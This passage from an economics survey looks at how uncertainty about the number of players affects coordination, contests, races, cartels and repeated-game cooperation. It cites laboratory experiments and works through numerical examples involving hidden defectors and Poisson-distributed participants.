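The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Students chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only when the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50 percent. In a group of sixteen, each of the other fifteen then has to be about 95 percent likely to choose 7.

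Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that in groups of 14 to 16 students, 72 percent had reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. The students understood the game well enough. When effort became free, 96 percent were choosing the highest effort, 7, by the fifth round, and when the cost returned, 84 percent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. In pairs that stayed together, 12 out of 14 reached the highest effort.

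Large groups can do better if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) used a similar game, starting with a pair and adding people until there were twelve. In all five groups that began with twelve members, somebody ended up choosing the lowest effort. Nine other groups grew slowly, and their newcomers had seen the earlier results. Three of these kept everyone at 7 throughout their growth, and two more stayed above the minimum for at least their first few rounds at full size. In three further groups the newcomers had not seen the results, and all three groups had collapsed by the time they had eight members. The existing members knew the newcomers were uninformed, which may have made them more cautious too.

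Even results from groups of ten do not always hold in larger groups. Arifovic, Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large!*, studied bank runs in an experiment where leaving money in the bank paid less as more of the others withdrew. When withdrawing was attractive enough, small groups left their money in, which was better for everyone, while large groups withdrew it.

In all these experiments people knew how many others were playing. They were unsure what the others would do, and less sure in larger groups. This is consistent with the theory but does not test its claims about an unknown number of players. None of these studies varied the expected number of players while hiding the actual number, or gave people slightly different estimates of it. Ioannou and Makris did draw the number from a Poisson distribution, but its mean was always 17 and everyone knew that. In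 van Huyck and colleagues' game, players also learned the lowest effort after each round, so a defector could not stay hidden for long.

### How many hidden defectors are too many?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, gives a sense of the numbers. A country is deciding whether to stop fishing a depleted stock. It trusts its known partners to stop, but there may be hidden fleets, and their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. Stopping is worth 1 if nobody fishes and 0 if anybody does. Continuing to fish is worth 0.6 either way, so it is safe for the country, if not for the fish. The chance that there are no hidden fleets is $e^{-\lambda}$, so stopping pays only if

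$$e^{-\lambda} > 0.6, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda < 0.51$$

An average of half a hidden fleet is thus enough to end the agreement, even though there is probably no hidden fleet. A little suspicion of each country is enough to produce that average. If each of ten countries independently has a 5 percent chance of having a secret fleet, the expected number of secret fleets is 0.5, and the chance that there are none is 59.9 percent.

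The limit depends heavily on what the country can get without cooperation, and on whether the stock could survive some cheating.

| Value of continuing to fish | Largest $\lambda$ if one hidden fleet ruins the stock | Largest $\lambda$ if the stock survives one but not two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.38 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.44 |

An agreement that can survive one violator therefore works under far more suspicion than one that can survive none. The limit on $\lambda$ is lower if a country that stops fishing in vain gets a negative payoff. If that payoff is −1, the country needs an 80 percent chance that there are no hidden fleets, so $\lambda$ has to be below 0.22. Inspection can help by lowering $\lambda$, but signing up more honest countries lowers it only if some of them would otherwise have fished in secret.

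So far only the mean has varied. The spread has a separate effect, which can work in the opposite direction. Suppose there are exactly two other fleets and each cheats with probability 0.3. Both hold back 49 percent of the time. If the number of other fleets is instead Poisson with a mean of two, the number of cheats is Poisson with a mean of 0.6, and there are none 55 percent of the time. The expected number of cheats is 0.6 in both cases, but the chance of no cheats is higher in the Poisson case because there may be only one other fleet, or none, and this more than offsets the chance of more than two.

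Uncertainty about $\lambda$ itself has the same effect. If $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, its average is 0.6, but the chance of no hidden fleets is 65 percent. Stopping is then worthwhile, though it would not be if $\lambda$ were known to be 0.6. Uncertainty helps only when one cheat is fatal. If the stock can survive one cheat, its chance of survival is 91 percent with exactly two other fleets but 88 percent with the Poisson number, so uncertainty makes survival less likely.

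When hidden fleets add to the known ones, the rise in the mean number of fleets matters more. If an unknown number of hidden fleets, averaging one, joins two known fleets, and each fleet still cheats with probability 0.3, the chance that nobody cheats falls from 49 to 36 percent.

The model also assumes that the country is certain its known partners will stop. Suppose instead that two countries both need to stop for restraint to work, and that each has a slightly different estimate of $\lambda$. Each plans to stop if its estimate is below some cut-off. A country whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it gives the other an even chance of stopping. It therefore puts the chance that nobody fishes at $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\lambda}$, which is never more than 50 percent.

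If continuing to fish is worth 0.6, no cut-off can satisfy both countries, and they keep fishing however small $\lambda$ is. If it is worth 0.4, they can both stop only while $\lambda$ is below 0.22, whereas a country that was sure its partner would stop would do the same for any $\lambda$ up to 0.92. The mere possibility of a hidden fleet can have this effect, because each country also has to worry about how seriously the other takes it. If they settled on one public estimate, both stopping would again be an equilibrium for any $\lambda$ up to 0.92 if fishing is worth 0.4, or up to 0.51 if it is worth 0.6, but both continuing to fish would still be an equilibrium too.

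## Does a race get fiercer when the number of rivals is unknown?

A hidden fleet can spoil a fishing agreement without harming a country that keeps fishing, but a hidden rival in a race can take the prize. Economists call such a race a contest, a game in which players put effort into winning a prize that only one of them can have. Firms compete this way for patents, and lobbyists for a politician's favour.

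The standard model is the lottery contest, in which a player's chance of winning is her share of everyone's total effort, as if each unit of effort bought a raffle ticket. Suppose the prize is worth 1, there are $n$ players, and each of the others spends $x$. A player who spends $y$ wins with probability $y/(y+(n-1)x)$, and another unit of effort raises that probability by $(n-1)x/(y+(n-1)x)^2$. In a symmetric equilibrium $y$ equals $x$, and the last unit of effort has to earn exactly what it costs:

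$$\frac{n-1}{n^2 x} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

| Players | Each spends | All spend together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

A lone player wins no matter how much she spends, so she spends nothing. Each player spends the most when there are two players. With more players, each spends less because she has a smaller chance of winning, but total spending keeps rising.

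If the players don't know how many they are, the same condition has to hold on average. With $h(n)$ again as a player's probability for a total of $n$, each spends

$$x = \sum_n h(n)\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

A player who knows there are three contestants spends 0.22 of the prize. If she thinks one and five contestants are equally likely, she spends 0.08, the average of the 0 she would spend if she knew she was alone and the 0.16 she would spend if she knew there were five. Nearly all of this drop comes from the chance that she is alone. If the possible numbers were two, three and four, she would still spend 0.22.

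### Why doubt usually lowers the total

Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, prove that players together spend less when their number is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same average, as long as there is certain to be at least one player. Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that this may explain why lobbyists and others who compete for government favours spend much less than earlier theories predicted.

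For the lottery contest, the result follows from the weighting described earlier, by which a player gives a total of $n$ the probability $nP(n)/m$, where $P(n)$ and $m$ are an outsider's probability and average. Putting this into the formula for $x$ and multiplying by the average number of players gives the expected total:

$$m x = \sum_n P(n)\,\frac{n-1}{n} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

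With a fixed number $m$, the total would be $1 - 1/m$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $1/n$ is larger than $1/m$, so the expected total is smaller when the number is uncertain. For example, if an outsider thinks that one and five contestants are equally likely, a contestant drawn from a large pool believes there are five with probability 5/6 and spends 0.13. The expected total is 0.40, compared with 0.67 for a fixed three.

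Whether uncertainty makes the contest fiercer depends on how players weight the possible group sizes. Suppose the number of players is either three or seven, with equal probability. Players who weight the larger group more heavily spend 0.15 each, for an expected total of 0.76, which is below the 0.80 that five known players would spend. But players who would have been in the contest anyway keep the probabilities at one half and spend 0.17 each, for an expected total of 0.86. For them, uncertainty makes the contest slightly fiercer, because once there are more than three contestants, each additional one reduces individual effort by less than the one before.

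It also matters whether somebody is certain to take part. In a lottery contest where the number of players follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, expected total spending is about 0.15, whereas a single known contestant would spend nothing. Uncertainty raises total spending when the mean is below about 1.3 and lowers it when the mean is higher.

*Contests with a stochastic number of players* (Lim and Matros, 2009) studies a fixed pool of potential players who each take part with the same independent probability. It finds that individual spending rises with this probability up to a single peak and then falls. By the formula above, a contestant in a pool of ten spends 0.14 of the prize if each of the others takes part with probability 10 percent, 0.19 if that probability is 25 percent, and 0.09 if all ten are certain to take part. A larger pool makes each contestant spend more when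 participation is unlikely, but less when it is certain. At a probability of 10 percent, a contestant spends only 0.025 of the prize in a pool of two, compared with 0.14 in a pool of ten.

A possible hidden rival greatly changes how much a player spends if she thought she had no rivals, but hardly changes it if she was already competing. A firm that believes it is alone spends nothing. If it learns that there is an even chance of one hidden rival, who would know about the firm, it spends 0.11 of the prize, and the rival, if it exists, spends 0.22. Usually, though, there are known rivals as well as hidden ones. With two known firms and an even chance of a hidden third, each known firm cuts its spending from 0.25 to 0.24 of the prize, and the third would spend 0.21. The expected total rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but only because there may be another firm in the race.

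### Contests in the laboratory

People in contest experiments usually spend more than theory predicts, and some spend so much that they would earn more by spending less, whatever the others did. In *Contests with group size uncertainty*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017) tested whether this also happens when people don't know how many opponents they have. Each lottery contest had a fixed pool of potential players, who each took part independently with the same probability. The experimenters tested four combinations, varying both the pool size and the probability.

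Effort changed across the four combinations largely as the formula predicts, and its level was also close to the prediction in most of them. Subjects did not overspend when they had a real chance of being the only player, which Boosey and colleagues call their most surprising result. They overspent substantially when both the pool and the probability were large, so that almost everyone could expect opponents. Boosey and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people enjoy winning for its own sake and misjudge probabilities.

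This suggests that uncertainty about the number of rivals reduces spending more than the theory predicts, since it removes the overspending as well as lowering the equilibrium. However, the comparison is with earlier experiments in which the number was fixed. The experiment on announcing the number, described below, is a more direct test.

Uncertainty has a similar effect on contests between teams. *Contests between groups of unknown size* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) shows that teams invest less in total when their sizes are random and hidden than when their sizes are fixed at the same average, provided the possible sizes are distributed symmetrically between the teams.

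### A race in which doubt adds fuel

Uncertainty about the number of rivals can also make competition fiercer. *Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2022) studies firms that each choose how much of a good to produce, a model Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced in 1838. The price is $1-Q$, where $Q$ is the total output, and cannot fall below zero. Production costs nothing. If there are $n$ firms and they know it, each produces $1/(n+1)$.

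When the number of firms instead follows a Poisson distribution, uncertainty can lower or raise output, depending on the expected number of firms. With one expected firm, each active firm produces 0.40, less than the 0.50 that a firm that knew it was alone would produce. With two expected firms, there are two equilibria, one with less output than when the number is known and one with more. With three or more, firms in every equilibrium produce more than they would if they knew the number, and more than twice as much when the expected number is large.

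An example without the Poisson distribution shows why. Six firms could enter a market, and each enters with probability one half, so an outsider expects three firms. If the number were fixed at three, each would produce 0.25. An active firm expects 2.5 rivals, and would produce about 0.22 if it planned for that average. But half of the time it faces three or more rivals, and then the price is zero and the firm's output doesn't affect its profit. It therefore plans only for zero, one or two rivals. Given that range, it expects about 1.56 rivals, and its best output is 16/57, or about 0.28.

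De Sinopoli and colleagues describe this as a bet on having few competitors. In a lottery contest, a player who turns out to be alone has wasted her effort, so the chance of being alone lowers her effort. A Cournot firm that turns out to be alone has a whole market to sell to, so that chance raises its output. If there are many rivals, a contestant loses her effort, but a firm with no production costs loses nothing by producing too much.

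The bet is less attractive if output is costly. For any given expected number of firms, firms still overproduce if the cost per unit is small enough. But if the cost stays fixed while the expected number of firms grows without limit, output approaches what it would be if the firms knew how many there were. De Sinopoli and colleagues note that steel, cement, glass and coal producers often face an unknown number of competitors and often overproduce. This is consistent with their model but does not test it, because overproduction can have many other causes.

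Whether uncertainty about the number of rivals makes a race fiercer thus depends on what a player would do if she had none. The chance that she is alone makes her compete less hard if she would relax without rivals, and harder if she would take full advantage of their absence. The effect also depends on who bears the losses when there turn out to be many rivals.

### Does it help to announce the number?

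In the basic lottery contest, announcing the number of contestants makes no difference to spending on average, even if doubt about the number usually lowers it. Players who don't know the number spend the average of what they would spend at each possible number, weighted by their own probabilities. If one and five contestants are equally likely, the expected total spending is 0.40 of the prize whether or not the organiser reveals the number.

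Announcing the number of contestants still changes effort in each case. It reduces a lone contestant's effort from 0.13 to zero and raises the total effort of five contestants from 0.67 to 0.80. In this model, the two effects cancel out.

They also cancel when the number of contestants follows a Poisson distribution, according to *Population uncertainty and revealing contestants* (2021). But this applies only to total spending. An organiser who cares about the winner's spending should reveal the number of contestants if the expected number is large and conceal it if the expected number is small.

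*Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) surveys the theory and reports that, under other rules for turning effort into a chance of winning, hiding the number of rivals can either raise or lower effort. It also presents the first experiment on the question in which people chose whether to enter. In it, 216 students at Florida State University played 41 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, students received 120 points and could either enter a lottery contest for a prize of 120 points or stay out and collect a sure payment. The payment was 6 points in some sessions, which made entry attractive, and 48 in others. In half of the sessions, before investing, entrants learned how many others had entered. In the rest, they never found out.

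The table shows the results for rounds 26 to 40, once behaviour had settled. Disclosure makes no difference to either prediction.

| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Entered (predicted) | Average investment per entrant (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Announced | 57% (77%) | 35.4 (19.9) |
| 6 points | Hidden | 48% (77%) | 44.6 (19.9) |
| 48 points | Announced | 37% (23%) | 45.7 (20.5) |
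| 48 points | Hidden | 36% (23%) | 28.9 (20.5) |

With the high payment, entrants invested 58 percent more when they knew how many had entered. Counting students who stayed out as investing nothing, investment averaged about 17 points per student when the number was announced and 10 when it was hidden, a significant difference. An entrant who learned that she was alone could win by investing nothing, so announcing the number should have reduced investment in those cases. But groups of two or three who knew their number overspent by so much that total investment still rose.

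With the low payment, disclosure appeared to lower the average investment, but the difference was not significant and the total per student hardly changed. More students entered when they knew they would learn the number of rivals, which the theory does not predict.

Students entered less often than predicted in some sessions and more often in others, which explains part of the gap between predicted and observed investment. With the actual entry rates, the formula predicts an investment of about 23 or 24 points in all four conditions. Entrants invested about a fifth more than that in the calmest condition, and from one and a half times to nearly twice as much in the others.

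Boosey and colleagues attribute the overspending to the pleasure of winning combined with regret, because an entrant who loses has also given up the sure payment. This regret would matter more when the payment is 48 points than when it is 6. They recommend concealing the number of entrants when effort is wasteful, as in lobbying, and revealing it when effort is useful, especially if few are likely to enter.

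That advice applies to contests much like theirs, in which a sole entrant gets the prize without effort. The effect can also be the opposite. Boosey and colleagues cite an experiment by Aycinena and Rentschler in which concealing the number of bidders raised more money in sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid their own bid.

### Races decided by timing

In many races, the outcome depends on when a player acts rather than how much she spends. A scientist with a promising result can publish now or spend another six months checking it, but she may get nothing if somebody else publishes first. Game theorists call this a pre-emption game. If both players know from the start that they have a rival, each has a reason to move just before the other, which gives the other a reason to move earlier still. In the standard model, they keep moving earlier until moving first is worth nothing.

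Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, model a race between two players, neither of whom knows whether the other has entered yet. Each gets an idea at a random time and keeps it secret. The value of moving first, $L(t)$, rises until some best date and then falls. The first player to move gets this value and reveals that they were in the race, while the other gets nothing.

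Suppose a rival is equally likely to get the idea in any month, given that she has not had it yet, and would publish at once. Waiting a little longer then adds $L'(t)$ to the value of the idea but risks losing $L(t)$ at a rate $\lambda$, the rate at which the rival gets the idea. Waiting pays only until the two are equal:

$$\frac{L'(t)}{L(t)} = \lambda$$

This gives the latest date, $T_2$, to which anybody waits. Players who have the idea earlier can't all plan to wait until then, because each would gain by moving slightly sooner. In equilibrium their moves are spread over a period before $T_2$ in such a way that every date in it is equally good. Somebody who moves at the start of this period, $T_1$, is certain to be first. Somebody who waits until $T_2$ wins only if the rival has still not had the idea. So

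$$L(T_1) = e^{-\lambda T_2}\,L(T_2)$$

Suppose the value of publishing in month $t$ is $1 - ((12-t)/10)^2$ up to month 12 and falls slowly after that. Publishing is then worth nothing in month 2 and the most in month 12.

| What a player with the idea believes | When she publishes |
|---|---|
| She will never have a rival | Month 12 |
| A rival may get the idea, at a rate of 2 percent a month | Between months 7.5 and 11.0 |
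| A rival may get the idea, at a rate of 10 percent a month | Between months 4.1 and 7.9 |
| A rival has had the idea from the start | Month 2 |

At 2 percent a month, the chance that a rival will have had the idea by month 12 is only about one in five. Yet this risk shortens preparation by 1 to 4.5 months and reduces the idea's value to its owner from 1 to 0.79. In a lottery contest, a player who thinks she may be alone saves effort, because if she is alone she needs none. In this race, taking her time is risky because she may not be alone, so even an unlikely rival makes her hurry, though less than a certain one would.

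Anyone who had the idea before $T_2$ publishes by then, so each month without a publication between $T_1$ and $T_2$ makes it more likely that there is no rival yet. If nobody has published by $T_2$, a player can be sure that nobody else had the idea before then. But a rival could still get it at any moment, so in the 10 percent case, someone who gets the idea in month 9 publishes at once, even though she would have waited until month 12 if she were certain of being alone. The inference from silence depends on the players knowing how much a rival stands to gain by waiting, because a rival with a different best date could stay silent for longer.

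*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) extends the analysis to academic competition. When two researchers differ in ability, the one who makes discoveries faster also lets ideas mature for longer, perhaps because a slower rival is less of a threat. In Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, scientists choose both which projects to enter and how long to work on them. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these most and do them worst.

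Players can also know that they have a rival without knowing how far the rival has got. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms whose inventions improve in random steps. Each firm keeps its progress secret until it files a patent. In the equilibrium they study, each firm files once its invention is good enough, and its standard drops over time because it increasingly fears that the other is about to file.

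Even so, under fairly general conditions on the payoffs, the firms wait longer on average than they would if each could see the other's progress. A firm that sees a rival close to filing wants to file first, and the rival, knowing this, wants to file sooner still. Secrecy reduces this rush because neither firm knows how close the other is, but it doesn't eliminate it. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention, two firms that pooled their information and shared the proceeds would wait longer than two competitors that keep their progress secret.

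The effect of hidden information on haste therefore depends on what a competitor would otherwise believe or see. The possibility of a rival makes a scientist hurry if she would otherwise believe she was alone, but a firm that would otherwise watch its rival catch up hurries less when it cannot see the rival's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that the growth of industrial espionage may have contributed to the rise in patenting since the mid-1980s by making secrets harder to keep, alongside changes in patent law that favoured inventors.

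## Can repeated dealings sustain cooperation when defectors are hidden?

Villagers who share a fishing ground meet again every season, so anyone who overfishes this year can expect the others to respond next year. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game round after round. A player still gains more in any single round by defecting, but may lose the others' cooperation from then on.

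Whether this threat works depends on how much the players care about the future, which theorists measure by the discount factor, $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, either because the players are impatient or because the dealings have a 10 percent chance of ending before then. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth $1/(1-\delta)$, or 10 here.

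Suppose ten players decide every round whether to contribute to a public good. A contribution costs 1 and gives 0.3 to each of the ten, so the contributor loses 0.7. If all ten contribute, each gets 2 a round. They follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each player contributes at first but stops for good once anybody else stops. A player who defects gets 2.7 in that round and nothing afterwards, while contributing is worth $2/(1-\delta)$. Contributing is therefore at least as good as defecting if $\delta$ is 0.26 or more.

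Now suppose that $k$ of the ten never contribute, whatever happens, and that everybody knows this. The others disregard these permanent defectors and stop only if somebody new defects. A contributor gets $0.3(10-k)-1$ a round, and a new defector gets $0.3(9-k)$ once, so contributing pays if

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.7}{0.3(9-k)}$$

| Permanent defectors | Each contributor gets per round | Smallest discount factor |
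|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 7 | −0.1 | None |

With seven permanent defectors, the other three would lose money by contributing, so no threat can keep them going.

The players don't need to know the size of the group, because the condition for sustaining cooperation depends only on the number of contributors, $10-k$. It would be the same if a hundred hidden players also enjoyed the public good without using any of it up. But the players do need to see the number of contributors soon after it changes. If a defector can collect 2.7 in each of five rounds before the others notice, the smallest discount factor that sustains cooperation with no permanent defectors rises from 0.26 to 0.76. If the others take ten rounds to notice, it rises to 0.87.

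### Larger groups in the laboratory

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, tested whether group size affects cooperation when the smallest discount factor that can sustain it stays the same. Students in Düsseldorf played in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. In the basic version, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6, whatever the group size. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium at any discount factor above one half, and the discount factor in the experiment was far higher. Each game lasted a minute on average and ended at a random moment. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and they saw what share of the group was cooperating but not who.

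Players in pairs cooperated 57 percent of the time and players in groups of nine 13 percent, averaged over three versions of the payoffs. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but groups of four or more did not, and they almost entirely stopped cooperating within the first minute of a game.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to doubt about what the others will do. If each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, cooperation lasts only if everyone chooses grim trigger. With the basic payoffs, a player in a pair should cooperate if she thinks there is even a 0.2 percent chance that her partner will. In a group of nine, she should cooperate only if she thinks each of the other eight is at least 45 percent likely to do so. These results come from only three sessions of about 24 people. In three further sessions, players could choose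 intermediate levels of cooperation with a slider, and they cooperated much less.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a similar experiment that Boczoń and colleagues (2025) ran independently. Its groups had two, four or ten players, and a player benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. Boczoń and colleagues also studied how communication affects players' doubts about each other. All players in both experiments knew the size of their group, so neither experiment tested population uncertainty.

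### When the number of permanent defectors is unknown

In the ten-player example, everyone knew how many players would never contribute. Suppose instead that each player has an independent 10 percent chance of being a permanent defector, and that the others see only the number of contributions. A player who chooses to contribute nothing from the first round on then looks like one more permanent defector. If the others accept the first-round number, whatever it is, and punish only later defections, pretending to be a permanent defector earns 0.7 more in every round and is never punished.

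The players can avoid this by fixing in advance how many may hold back in the first round. If more do, or if anybody defects later, everyone stops cooperating for good. The table shows a player's expected payoff per round if the players are very patient.

| Defectors accepted in the first round | Chance that cooperation lasts if she contributes | Value of contributing | Value of pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
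| 0 | 39% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.67 | 1.98 |

Tolerating one defector works, but tolerating two does not, because a player pretending to be a permanent defector would then usually go unpunished. With a limit of one, two permanent defectors end cooperation, although the other eight players could have continued profitably if they had known how many defectors there were. Knowing this would raise the value of contributing to 1.73.

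### Punishing when only a noisy total is visible

Players often cannot even count the defectors. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that somebody has cheated or only that demand was weak. In their equilibrium, the firms respond to any price below a certain trigger with a price war, in which they compete normally for a fixed number of periods before limiting output again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the firms know that weak demand causes every price war. They still have to go through with each one, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

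The same approach can work in the ten-player example. Suppose the players see a suspiciously low total in 10 percent of rounds if everyone contributes, and in 20 percent if one player defects. After a low total, they all stop contributing for a while. If the discount factor is 0.95, the stoppage has to last at least seven rounds to deter defection. Even if no one ever defects, the players will contribute for an average of ten rounds and then stop for seven. If one defection raised the chance of a low total only from 10 to 15 percent, no stoppage would be long enough to deter defection.

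A hidden defector can ruin this arrangement. Suppose one of the ten never contributes, so the total looks low in 20 percent of rounds, and a second defection would raise this to 30 percent. The second defection is as easy to detect as the first, but cooperation is now worth less to the contributors and breaks down so often that even the threat of ending it permanently no longer deters them from defecting. If they knew about the permanent defector, they could lower the total they treat as suspicious. Green and Porter assume that firms know how many they are and how demand varies, so the firms are uncertain only about current demand. An uncounted producer would push down the price in every period, which the cartel could mistake for weak demand or for cheating by a member.

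### Punishment that spreads through a crowd

In a large population, people may not know whom they are dealing with. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied a population whose members meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees only what her partner does and never learns who the partner is, so she cannot recognise a cheat and punish him if they meet again.

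Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if everyone follows a "contagion" strategy, cooperating until someone defects against them and then defecting against everyone. One defection creates a second defector, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In a population of 1,000, almost everyone would be defecting after about fifteen rounds. A player who cares about later rounds therefore has a reason not to defect first.

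Players who meet a defector also need a reason to start defecting themselves, since they might prefer to keep cooperating and slow the collapse of cooperation. In Kandori's version, they start defecting only if cooperating with a defector lowers their payoff enough. Ellison removed this restriction, first by letting players return to cooperation on a shared random signal, and then by showing that the signal was unnecessary.

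Kandori warned that contagion punishes innocent people and that a few mistakes could destroy cooperation. Ellison showed that a version of contagion still works when there is a little noise, meaning that everyone occasionally defects by accident. But in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that even under contagion strategies designed to tolerate noise, payoffs fall faster than in a fixed partnership as noise or the temptation to defect increases. Contagion is therefore better suited to dealings in which little is at stake.

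A permanent defector does more damage than occasional mistakes. Ellison acknowledged that contagion would not support cooperation if even one player always defected. He also thought it implausible that everyone in a large population is rational and knows the others' strategies.

### A few bad apples

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that under fairly general conditions no strategy, including ones cleverer than contagion, can sustain cooperation in large anonymous groups with permanent defectors. The result is called an anti-folk theorem, after the "folk theorem" that sufficiently patient players with enough information about each other's past behaviour can sustain cooperation in a group of any size.

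The theorem assumes that a player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many others take each action. Defectors must also do better than cooperators in every round, as in a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Finally, some players may be permanent defectors, and their number must be hard to predict, so that any number $n$ is about as likely as $n+1$.

A rational player who always defects makes a group with $n$ permanent defectors look like one with $n+1$. If both numbers are about equally likely, her defection barely changes how she can expect the others to behave. In equilibrium she cannot gain by always defecting, so permanent defectors cannot earn much more than rational players. But permanent defectors earn more in every round in which rational players cooperate, so such rounds must be rare.

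This holds however patient the players are, and even if they observe every action perfectly. In earlier work on large groups, cooperation failed because one player's action hardly affected what the others saw, and enough patience could make up for that.

An earlier working paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), gives an upper limit on the rational players' average payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the partner gets −1. If each player is independently a permanent defector with the same probability, the limit is twice the probability of the most likely number of permanent defectors among the other players. When each player has a 10 percent chance of being a permanent defector, the limits are as follows.

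| Size of the group | Probability of the most likely number | Highest possible average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 0.03 |

In the group of 10,000, players can predict the share of permanent defectors closely, since it is almost certainly between 9 and 11 percent. But they cannot predict the exact number, which they would need to detect a single rational defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but do not prove, that patient players could cooperate if they knew the exact number of permanent defectors, even if it were large.

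The theorem does not rule out cooperation if the average number of permanent defectors stays fixed as the group grows. The distribution of that number then approaches a Poisson distribution. If the average is one, the group has a 37 percent chance of having no permanent defectors, and very patient players who use contagion strategies get 37 percent of the value of full cooperation.

Players may defect permanently out of ignorance rather than malice. Sugaya and Wolitzky also consider an industry in which some firms do not realise that the others are trying to limit output, and so compete as usual. If the number of such firms is hard to predict, the industry's total profit falls towards zero as the number of firms grows, however patient the others are.

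People can protect themselves by dealing in smaller groups, but they then give up some trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the gains from trade grow in proportion to the group and its members use contagion strategies, the best group size is about one divided by the chance that a given person is a permanent defector. If that chance is 2 percent, the best group has about 50 members and a 36 percent chance of containing no permanent defector. A group of 100 would offer twice as much trade but have only a 13 percent chance of containing none. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that players could sustain more forgiving strategies, which would allow groups of about 100 with the payoffs above. Older theories explain small groups by people being too impatient to cooperate more widely, but hidden defectors give even perfectly patient people a reason to keep their groups small.

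### What identities, records and communication can restore

Players who can recognise each other can punish a defector without punishing everyone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, contrast small groups, whose members can identify and exclude anyone who misbehaved, with large ones that have to rely on contagion. In a prisoner's dilemma with recognisable partners, each pair can treat its meetings as a separate repeated game and use grim trigger within it, so a permanent defector ends cooperation only in her own relationships.

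Cooperation is hard to sustain in a large population because any two members rarely meet. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that when people meet others often but any particular partner seldom, a small chance that each person is a permanent defector rules out cooperation unless partners can talk before they act. In the simplest arrangement, described in the earlier working paper, each player keeps a blacklist of people who have defected against a rational player. Partners share their blacklists before each game, and everyone defects against the people on them.

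How patient players must be depends on how fast they can identify defectors. A player cares about roughly $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds. For a group of $N$ to cooperate, this number must be large compared with $N$ if each pair polices itself, but only compared with $\log N$ if players share blacklists. In a group of 10,000, $\log N$ is about 9. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that without communication, cooperation is impossible if $1/(1-\delta)$ is small compared with $\sqrt{N}$, which is 100 here. In each round, a player learns only whether her partner cooperated, so she needs at least that many rounds to gather enough information about who the defectors are. These figures are orders of magnitude, not exact thresholds.

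Players can rely on public records instead of talking to one another. Kandori proved that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with their behaviour. A player then needs to know only her partner's current label, not the partner's whole history.

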